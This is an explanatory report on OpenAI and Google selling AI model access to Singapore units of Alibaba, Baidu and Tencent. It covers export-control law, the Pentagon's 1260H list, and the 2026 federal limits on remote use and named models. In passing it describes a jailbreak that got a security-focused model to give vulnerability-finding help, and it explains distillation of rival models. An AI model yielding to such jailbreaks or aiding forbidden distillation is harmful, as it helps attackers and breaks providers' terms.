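# OpenAI and Google's AI sales to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

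## What OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied AI services to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three groups were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to China's military. The sales were legal, but they revived an argument in Washington over whether the United States should restrict AI models as it already restricts advanced chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

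The Financial Times first reported the sales around 10 July. OpenAI and Google both gave the newspaper statements, which other outlets then repeated. Nearly everything public about the sales comes from those statements. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* is one of the fuller accounts.

### The buyers

Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, grew out of online shopping and also runs a large cloud-computing business. Baidu operates China's best-known search engine. Tencent, based in Shenzhen, owns the messaging app WeChat and many video games. Companies like these can use a good AI model for everyday work such as writing software or answering customers, but they also build their own AI. Alibaba has a family of models called Qwen, Baidu has Ernie, and Tencent has a chatbot called Yuanbao. Tencent launched a campaign for Yuanbao to give away a billion yuan in cash gifts around the Lunar New Year, according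 to The Information. OpenAI and Google were therefore selling to competitors, which is the source of most of the worry about the sales.

Singapore is a natural place for such a sale. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) describes it as one of the first places where leading American and Chinese AI companies are both building a regional presence. Alibaba has had some success there, as SEA-LION, a Singaporean project that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, has replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen. An Alibaba company in Singapore may therefore have plenty of local business, rather than exist only on paper. Neither OpenAI nor Google has said whether it used American models for that business.

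The buyers are subsidiaries, which are companies that another company owns or controls. The company at the top of a chain of ownership is called the ultimate parent, and each company in the chain is legally separate. A subsidiary registered in Singapore (a "Singapore unit" when its ultimate parent is Chinese) signs contracts in its own name and is subject to Singapore's courts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) states that such a unit can therefore enter contracts that its parent in mainland China cannot.

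A legally separate subsidiary may still work closely with its parent day to day. The parent normally chooses the subsidiary's directors and can set its priorities, and engineers in the two places may work on the same product. An employee in Singapore can email an American model's output to Hangzhou within a minute. Much of the disagreement about these sales is over whether to judge them by the subsidiary's separate legal status or by who owns it.

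### What access to a model involves

Companies that supply commercial AI usually keep the model on their own servers and sell customers the use of it, which is called model access. A customer opens an account and gets a key, which works like a password for programs. The customer's software then sends a request, such as a question or a file of code to correct, over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The provider runs the model on the request, sends back the result and bills for the amount of text processed. A chatbot app is also a form of model access, but a person types the requests.

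Having the model itself means having its weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, alter it, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, as Alibaba has with many Qwen models. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, and no account of the Singapore sales suggests that the buyers received any weights.

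A provider can log what an API customer sends, cap how much it may send, and close its account, but can do none of this to someone running downloaded weights. Even with an API, the provider can't take back answers it has already given.

Those answers can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) calls it a common technique in the industry, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A developer sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model, saves the replies and trains its own model to give similar ones. If this goes well, the new model gains some of the stronger model's ability for less than it would cost to develop from scratch. A company may do this with its own models to get a cheaper version of an expensive one, and nobody objects. The dispute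 is about customers who do it to a supplier's model to build a rival, which the American providers' terms forbid.

Distillation can, at least in principle, be done through an ordinary paid API account, without the model's weights or a break-in. This is why a sale that transfers no technology in the usual sense can still worry people who want to slow Chinese AI down.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web, that it does not let customers in mainland China use its models directly. It accepts some Chinese-owned firms elsewhere, provided it can apply its safeguards and monitor for abuse there. *OpenAI і Google продавали ШІ китайським компаніям із чорного списку Пентагону*, an article in the Ukrainian business outlet Економічна правда, reports that the permission also extends to firms headquartered in China. "We don't think nationality alone should decide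 access," OpenAI said.

The policy thus depends mainly on where the customer uses the model, though OpenAI also selects among customers. Il Sole 24 Ore gives OpenAI's wording as "certain companies", which implies that others don't qualify. No published account explains how OpenAI chooses companies or what they have to show.

OpenAI's block on mainland China predates the controversy. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start cutting off their access on 9 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* described this as enforcing an existing policy. Chinese AI developers immediately tried to win the affected customers. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI terminates API service to China*, Baidu offered new users a free move to Ernie, and Alibaba's cloud business offered free usage and help with switching. Two years later, Alibaba and Baidu were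 among the customers that OpenAI and Google confirmed. The 2024 block applied to unsupported regions, whether the user was a two-person start-up in Shanghai or Baidu, and was unrelated to the Pentagon's list.

OpenAI also disclosed that in June 2026, a month before the story ran, it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had reported the activity to the US government. Економічна правда reports that OpenAI disclosed this after the Financial Times had approached it for the story.

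This is the most informative thing either seller said, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI has published no evidence for the suspicion and no figure for the number of accounts or requests involved. It is also unclear who the "affiliated" users were, and OpenAI's statement fits two readings. If they worked for the Singapore unit that OpenAI was knowingly serving, then a customer admitted under the policy came under suspicion of doing what the safeguards are meant to prevent, and OpenAI's monitoring detected it after an unknown amount of copying. If they were employees elsewhere, or people using accounts that hid the connection, the episode would be much weaker evidence about the open sales and would mostly show that Alibaba-linked users had other ways to get access.

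Some reports describe the sales as ongoing and others as past. The distinction matters for OpenAI and Alibaba because a suspension in June may have ended some or all of that supply before anyone outside knew of it.

### What Google said

Google's statement was more general. The Next Web reported that Google said it offers its AI services in places including Singapore and Hong Kong, and that its terms of use prohibit distillation. Google added that geographic limits alone will not prevent distillation, because sophisticated users can get around them. Combs (2026) reported the company's defence of its safeguards the same day in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*.

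In the published accounts, Google does not describe selecting among Chinese-owned customers, as OpenAI does, and it reports no suspensions. Google may have found nothing to suspend, not looked as hard, or chosen to say less. Its terms of service ban distillation, which gives it grounds to close an account once it notices a breach. Detecting a breach is the hard part, and Google gave no detail about how it does so for these customers.

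Il Sole 24 Ore mentions Hong Kong in a sentence about both OpenAI and Google, but the other accounts mention it only in connection with Google. The July reports are therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI sells there.

Both companies were treating Chinese distillation as a serious problem before July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that they and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, were sharing information to detect it. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the three had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has responded to this concern by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

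### What the buyers said

Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web. None of them has given its own account of what its Singapore unit bought or why. Alibaba had meanwhile asked a US court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious". That challenge concerns its alleged military links and does not address distillation.

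Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a change in its policy towards these customers by early December 2026, and no fuller reply from the buyers has surfaced. This silence is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a provider can drop or readmit a customer without telling anyone.

### Two errors in retellings

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Some summaries of the story wrongly attribute the 25,000 figure to OpenAI. Anthropic's allegation concerns accounts opened under false pretences, whereas OpenAI and Google sold to customers they knew.

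The mix-up is easy to make because companies had been making similar claims for months. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports an earlier accusation by Anthropic, from February, with similar figures of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. That accusation was against three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China about attempts to distil its models, but that letter concerned DeepSeek. OpenAI made its public claim about Alibaba in July, when it said it had suspended affiliated users on suspicion, but gave no figures.

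The other error comes from the word "blacklisted" in headlines from The Next Web, Free Press Journal and others. The 1260H list does not by itself forbid a private company to sell AI services to the companies named, which is why the same articles also call the sales legal. But a reader would reasonably take "blacklisted" to mean that Americans may not sell to them.

### What neither seller disclosed

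The confirmation shows that a commercial relationship existed, but it doesn't include most of the information needed to judge how much that relationship mattered.

- Nobody has named the models. "Advanced AI services" could mean the best model on sale at the time or a cheap, older one. Federal limits then covered only a handful of named models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 among them, so the law as well as the risk depends on the answer.
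- The legal entities are unknown. A group the size of Alibaba can own several companies in one country, and a cloud business that resells access to its own clients is a very different customer from a back office with forty staff.
- It is not clear who sold to whom. The reports name two sellers and three buyers in one breath. Free Press Journal comes nearest to saying that each seller served all three, but its sentence would also be true if, say, only Google had sold to Baidu.
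- There are no figures for volume or price. A few thousand requests a day would be enough to help a team of programmers. A serious attempt at distillation would probably need far more, so the volumes would be among the most useful facts to have.
- Neither company has said when the sales began, or whether all of them continue.
- The purposes are also undisclosed. The units may have used the models for customer service in Southeast Asia, for writing software, for testing Qwen or Ernie against an American competitor, or for something else.

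The missing dates matter because OpenAI quite possibly made most of its sales to Alibaba's Singapore unit, and conceivably all of them, before the Pentagon added its parent company to the list. The Pentagon added Alibaba only in June 2026, according to *Owner of Capitals, Wizards Should Cut Ties with Chinese Military Company Alibaba* (2026), a statement from the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. OpenAI suspended the Alibaba-affiliated users that same month.

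## Why the sales were legal under US rules

Whether OpenAI and Google could legally sell to the Singapore units depended mainly on the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a government licence for export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The Pentagon's 1260H list falls under a separate body of law, which mostly covers what the Pentagon may buy.

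### When an export needs a licence

An exporter has to consider the item, its destination, the end user and the end use.

The Commerce Control List is a technical catalogue of the items BIS controls most closely. A company that wants to export a fast chip finds the matching entry, which gives BIS's reasons for controlling the chip, and checks whether those reasons apply to the destination. The same chip may need a licence for China but not for Germany. Products not on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

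An ordinary product can still need a licence because of the customer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutes and people to whom exports need a licence, often including exports of everyday goods. Exporters can send an American office printer to most buyers in Shenzhen without a licence, but they need one to send it to the telecoms company Huawei, which BIS listed in 2019. Other rules depend on how the product will be used, and cover uses such as building missiles or biological weapons.

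The controls still apply to an item after its first sale. If a company in Singapore buys a controlled American chip and ships it to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, which may need its own licence. Setting up a subsidiary in Singapore is therefore not a lawful way to get controlled hardware into China.

These rules all cover items that move. The main law behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises controls on exports, re-exports and transfers of "items", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). When a customer uses a model through an API, the model stays where it is and only text comes back. BIS had taken a position on this kind of service long before anyone sold access to language models.

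### Why BIS does not treat hosted software as an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether US export regulations covered cloud computing, in which customers rent processing power on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) replied that they did not cover the service itself, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the company did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, and that a provider does not normally become the exporter when a customer sends its results to another country. By that reasoning, OpenAI would not be exporting anything to China if an employee of Alibaba's Singapore unit emailed a model's answers to Hangzhou.

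The company in that case rented out machines, whereas OpenAI and Google sell the use of their own software. Their sales are closer to the facts in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covered programs that foreign users run on an American server without downloading them. BIS found "no export of software", since the user sends data in and gets processed data back. The programs included encryption software that BIS restricts for certain foreign governments, but BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence even when those governments' officials used it on the server.

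Neither OpenAI nor Google has said where the models serving the Singapore units ran, but the location probably doesn't affect whether the sales were legal. The 2014 letter also covers a provider that lawfully installs its software abroad and lets foreign officials use it there, and BIS did not consider that a re-export either.

These letters are still a slightly weak legal basis for selling AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote them to answer particular companies' questions, and it warned in the 2009 letter that different facts may lead to different obligations. An index of the bureau's advisory opinions still listed both letters in May 2026, along with a 2011 opinion on cloud computing. The newest opinion listed was from September 2023, and none was about AI models.

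A language model writes new text, whereas the 2014 software processed the user's own data, and this difference could matter. BIS said in 2014 that a company might export technology even where it exported no software. The regulations define "technology" roughly as the information needed to develop, make or use a product. A corrected Python function is unlikely to raise any problem, but a reply with unpublished details of how to make a controlled chip tool might.

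The other difference is how much the provider knows. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running, whereas OpenAI says it monitors for abuse. In *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*, the Export Compliance Training Institute explains that a provider does not have to police its servers but is responsible for what it knows.

That knowledge matters because section 744.6 of the regulations restricts some services even when no item moves. The 2009 letter applies it to cloud computing. An American company needs a licence for a service that it knows will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2021, BIS widened the section to cover support for military intelligence in China and some other countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't avoid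 the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs. But a general suspicion that a customer's parent has military ties is not nearly enough to count as knowledge.

Treasury sanctions are separate from export controls, and they cover services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American provider with a user in Iran. BIS might not consider the provider to be exporting software, but the provider is still supplying a service that Treasury forbids. The US has no such embargo on Singapore.

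### What the Pentagon's list does

Congress created the 1260H list in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Defense Secretary to publish, every year until the end of 2030, the "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes the definition as broad. A company qualifies if China's military or certain other state bodies own it, control it or are affiliated with it, or if it counts as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian industry to strengthen its armed forces. Because the list covers only companies that operate in the United States, it is not a ranking of military importance. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten entities because it had found they did not operate there.

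Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, months after deciding that they belonged there. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reported that the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, had told Congress of that conclusion in October 2025, about three weeks before the US and Chinese presidents agreed a trade truce. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list that included both companies and withdrew it within minutes without explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

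The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only brief reasons for listing the three companies. Alibaba and Baidu have identical entries. Each is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and each contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Tencent's entry gives only an indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army. The notice does not describe any of these ties or mention any work for the military. The Pentagon publishes only the unclassified part of the list, so it may have better evidence, but the notice alone gives little reason to think that a Tencent office in Singapore would pass an AI model's answers to the army.

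At first a listing had almost no legal effect. Section 1260H itself set no immediate consequences, as Holland & Knight (2026) note, and WilmerHale call the early list a "name and shame" tool. Congress has since attached several restrictions to it:

- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts to buy from a listed company, or from a company under its control.
- From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that include those of a listed company, with an exception for components.
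- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not give contracts to a company that shares a lobbying firm with a listed company.

None of these restrictions stops Google from selling to Tencent. The first two limit what the Pentagon buys, and the lobbying rule limits whom its contractors hire. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) confirms that no rule tied to section 1260H independently prohibits exports to listed companies.

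The notice names dozens of subsidiaries of other Chinese groups but none of Alibaba's, Baidu's or Tencent's. The contracting ban still covers those three companies' subsidiaries, because it applies to any company that a listed company controls. In July 2026, the Pentagon therefore could not have signed a contract to buy from a Singapore unit that Tencent controlled, although Google could sell to it.

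### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued in June 2026 to get off the list. It argues that the listing is "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision that a court can set aside because a federal agency did not reason properly from the evidence. Alibaba denies any military ties and says the listing has already done it irreparable harm. Stempel and Chiacu (2026) reported that the company described itself to the court as "the principal gateway to the Chinese market" for many American businesses.

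Alibaba has so far won only on lobbying. Washington lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies to keep their other clients from losing Pentagon work, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). On 5 July Judge Eumi Lee temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying the lobbying rule to Alibaba. A preliminary injunction followed on 26 October. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that the injunction does not take Alibaba off the list and that the challenge to the listing itself continues.

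That challenge looks more promising than it did in June, when WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had so far defended its listings successfully because courts generally defer to agencies on such questions. In August, a judge in Washington blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company that the Pentagon had added on the same day as Alibaba. The judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The same month, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider its refusal to remove the drone maker DJI from the list. Neither ruling decides Alibaba's case. For example, the Pentagon's published grounds for listing WuXi included indirect state ownership, which it does not allege of Alibaba.

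A win for Alibaba would change the politics of the Singapore sales more than their legality, because the list never prohibited them.

### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

People often confuse the 1260H list with other American lists that have quite different effects.

| List | Kept by | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Defense Department | Pentagon contracts with listed companies and those they control, and with companies that share their lobbyists |
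| Entity List | BIS | Exports of items to the parties named, without a licence |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Exports of certain items to the military users named, without a licence |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans' trading in the named companies' shares and other securities |

Most readers probably take "blacklisted" to mean on the Entity List. The July reports of the sales mention only the Pentagon's list. That is reasonable evidence that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent themselves are not on the Entity List, because a licence requirement on companies of their size would have been central to the story. It is weaker evidence about their many subsidiaries, especially as nobody has named the Singapore units that bought the services.

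Whether an Entity List entry also covers a company's subsidiaries has been in dispute since September 2025, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. The rule extended BIS's restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more by listed ones. It took effect immediately, on 29 September, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). A subsidiary in Singapore would have needed the same licences as a listed parent in Shenzhen, even if BIS had not named the subsidiary.

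The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months at the same time, and linked the decision to its trade talks with the United States. The two governments evidently bargain over the rule, so nobody can safely predict whether it will return in January.

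Even if the affiliates rule had been in force, the parents' place on the Pentagon's 1260H list would not have brought the Singapore units under it. According to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025), only the Entity List, the Military End-User List and, for some programmes, Treasury's main sanctions list trigger the rule.

If BIS put Tencent on the Entity List and let the affiliates rule return, Tencent's majority-owned unit in Singapore would need a licence for American chips, software it downloaded, and probably private model weights. It could still use a model through an API, unless BIS also changed its view of hosted software or wrote a new rule covering it.

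### A Tencent order in July 2026

In a hypothetical case, a wholly owned Tencent unit in Singapore opens an OpenAI API account in mid-July 2026 to get help writing software for its games. It orders a model outside the handful that federal limits then covered.

OpenAI would first have to work out whether it is exporting anything. The unit sends code to the model and gets corrected code back, while the model stays on OpenAI's servers. This is not an export of software under the reasoning of the 2014 letter. The unit's programmers may also download a small program that connects their software to the API, along with instructions for using it. The regulations don't cover these either if they are freely available to the public. OpenAI would have to classify any private technical help from its engineers, because unpublished instructions on how to use a service are technology subject to the rules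 under the 2009 letter. Routine advice to a customer in Singapore would probably not need a licence.

The export destination did not matter under US rules because the sales included no controlled item. Most ordinary software would face few restrictions on export to Singapore anyway.

The Pentagon says that Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the Chinese army, but the US rule on military end users does not cover API access, because it too applies to exports of items. The rule requires a BIS licence to export certain items to a "military end user" in China, which includes any company whose activities are intended to support military uses. The companies on BIS's Military End-User List are only examples, so exporters have to judge for themselves whether others fit the definition. BIS said in 2020 that a company's presence on an earlier Pentagon list was a "red flag" that called for further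 checks, and Morrison Foerster advises the same caution with the current list. If OpenAI were shipping servers to Tencent, it would have to find out who would use them and for what. It might sensibly ask the same questions before selling API access, although the rule does not require it to.

Without an export, only how the unit uses the AI could block the order. Section 744.6 would require a licence if OpenAI knew that the unit's work would directly assist a Chinese missile programme. Neither helping with game software nor Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list gives OpenAI that knowledge, so the order goes through.

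If the same order came from Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, most of the analysis would be the same. BIS does not treat access to hosted software as an export of software, so the stricter rules on exports to China would still not apply. The end-use rules would need a closer look because some depend on where the work happens, but a game studio would still meet them. OpenAI would reject the order under its own policy of not accepting customers in mainland China.

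For access to most hosted models in July 2026, registering a unit in Singapore made little difference under US export law. It mattered because OpenAI and Google were willing to sell there. The usual account, given by The Next Web, is that US export controls are based on named entities and places, and that a Chinese company can avoid them by registering a unit in Singapore. This is broadly right for chip shipments, though re-export rules limit what the unit can then do with the chips.

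### Oversight or choice

Il Sole 24 Ore reported that several experts see the lack of a general ban on supplying AI software to listed Chinese companies as a loophole. Calling it a loophole suggests that the government meant to restrict these sales but failed to.

This argument has some merit because the rules were old. Officials answered a question about rented computing power in 2009, when nobody could buy a model that can write software, so they were not deciding whether Tencent should be able to use one. The distinction between sending software abroad and letting foreigners use it from abroad made good sense when software was a fixed tool, but it makes less sense for a model whose answers can help a competitor train its own.

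BIS considered the question of hosted software in a 2009 letter, confirmed its answer in a 2014 letter, and was still publishing both about a month before the Singapore story. Congress has added consequences for companies on the 1260H list several times. It extended the contracting ban to companies under a listed company's control, so it had plainly taken subsidiaries into account. It could also have restricted sales to listed companies, but it restricted only purchases from them.

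The government has also since shown that it can restrict remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the remote computing rule of November 2026, which covers advanced chips in data centres that serve companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

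The federal government had already limited access to GPT-5.6 and a few other named models when the Financial Times published its story. This is the most direct evidence that allowing the sales was a choice. Officials had evidently considered who should be able to use American AI models, and they had restricted some, but not every model a Chinese-owned company might buy. It may be fair to call the legal position a loophole in 2009 or 2014, when nobody was thinking about such sales, but by July 2026 it was closer to a policy, though perhaps one that officials had reached by leaving an old rule alone.

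## Federal limits on named models and on remote computing

The US government acted twice in 2026 to limit foreigners' remote use of American AI. In June it barred them from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which would have excluded any Singapore unit along with every other customer in Singapore. In November BIS issued the remote computing rule, which specifically targets companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. But that rule applies to chips in data centres, and it probably doesn't cover a Singapore unit that only buys a model's answers through an API.

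### The June restrictions on named models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both that Friday. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had barred customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it from access. Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, saying it needed to be sure it complied. This is understandable, because a provider may know which country a corporate customer is in but rarely knows the citizenship of each employee who uses the account.

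The government publicly cited a jailbreak as its reason, meaning a way of wording requests so that a model gives help its safeguards are supposed to refuse. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told US officials about it. Mythos was a sensitive case because it was good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had limited the first Mythos release, in April, to selected companies for that reason.

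The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that the government would stop practically all new releases if it applied the same standard to every developer. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed the findings, said the researchers had obtained output that could help someone find vulnerabilities. They had also obtained test scripts that someone could develop into a demonstration of an attack.

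The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Semafor reported this on the word of one unnamed person, which is weak evidence, and the Washington Examiner treated it as unconfirmed. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so such a group would probably have had to hide its identity, use someone else's access or break in. If the suspicion was right, it is a reason to worry more about concealed users than about customers that buy openly, like the Singapore units.

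The legal basis for the directive is unclear. Its ban on foreign nationals inside the United States resembles the principle in export law that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS can also send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a particular item, without first writing a general rule. That would fit the directive's arrival within days of the models' release.

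Both routes, however, assume a transfer to foreigners, and BIS had held in 2014 that letting foreigners use hosted software does not export it. Lutnick may have relied on another power, or concluded that Mythos's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The department may also have left the point unsettled because it expected Anthropic to comply. Anthropic complied, so its withdrawal of the models is not evidence that a court would have upheld the directive.

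A restriction based on one flaw in a named model could end once the developer fixes the flaw. But the statements from that weekend did not specify what would count as a fix, or whether foreign customers would regain access at the same time as Americans.

The federal limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 matter more to the Singapore sales than those on Mythos, because OpenAI was willing to sell to Chinese-owned firms and Anthropic was not. The terms for GPT-5.6 may have differed from those in the directive to Anthropic. If they included the same ban on customers outside the United States, OpenAI could not have sold GPT-5.6 to either Alibaba's Singapore unit or Singapore Airlines while the ban lasted.

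The June directive, as reported, applied regardless of who owned the customer. Under its wording, a Californian subsidiary of Tencent with an all-American staff could have kept using Mythos 5, while a British hospital could not. The directive is therefore a poor model for a policy aimed at China, but it does show how quickly a provider would obey a federal limit on API access.

### Chinese companies' training abroad

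The November rule addresses Chinese companies that train their own models on American chips outside China. A developer in Hangzhou that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent a few thousand of them in Malaysia, for example. It sends its data and code there over the internet, trains the model for weeks or months, and downloads the finished weights. The chips never enter China, but the developer gets a model it can run at home, alter and sell, whereas an API customer gets only answers from someone else's model.

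This kind of renting was generally lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips themselves would require a licence. The legal basis was the same 2009 letter that supports API sales.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added that Chinese companies also got computing power from data centres in places where the United States had little control.

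One of the best-known cases involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that US officials suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Megaspeed also made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The second suspicion is more serious because shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal all along, while renting them out in Southeast Asia mostly was not.

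Chinese companies had a good reason to rent advanced AI chips, because their foreign subsidiaries could not freely buy them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. It was unclear which older chip rules survived, and some exporters came to doubt that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that it did. According to the law-firm commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the guidance covers subsidiaries regardless of where they are. For most of 2026, then, Tencent's Singapore unit could buy a rack of Nvidia's best chips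 only if its supplier got a licence, but it could rent the same rack from another company.

### How the November rule works

BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it takes effect without waiting for public comments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The new section 744.24 controls the supply of chips to data centres, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

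A firm selling servers to a Malaysian data centre therefore has to ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. The rule, as quoted by Johnson, calls for "robust due diligence" that extends to direct and indirect ownership. Both law firms read the restrictions as covering customers from embargoed countries wherever the data centre is. Johnson's article instead describes them as covering data centres located in those countries, which would make the rule almost useless against training in Malaysia.

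Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip.

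A start-up that rents 64 chips is well below the threshold, but a company training a competitive model would probably exceed it. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same TPP as the H100, and a cluster like that would be almost three times the threshold.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- An operator can't simply split a Chinese customer's work between two buildings, because data centres that share work and data over a network count together.
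- The rule covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks and then switches to a Chinese AI developer, the switch itself may need a licence.
- American export rules often stop applying to a foreign-made product with only a small share of American content. That allowance is unavailable here to a supplier who knows of the prohibited use.

Morrison Foerster says the key issues for comment include the threshold and how operators must add up computing across sites. It also suggests that operators consider using separate computers for Chinese-owned customers, which would at least make the total easier to count.

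Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption could be valuable to companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which have large shopping and media businesses. However, an operator would need a way to check that a customer who rents 5,000 chips for recommendations isn't also training a language model on them.

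Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every year or two. The rule also contains statements, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 letter may therefore have to worry about past as well as future contracts.

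### New chip licences for Singapore

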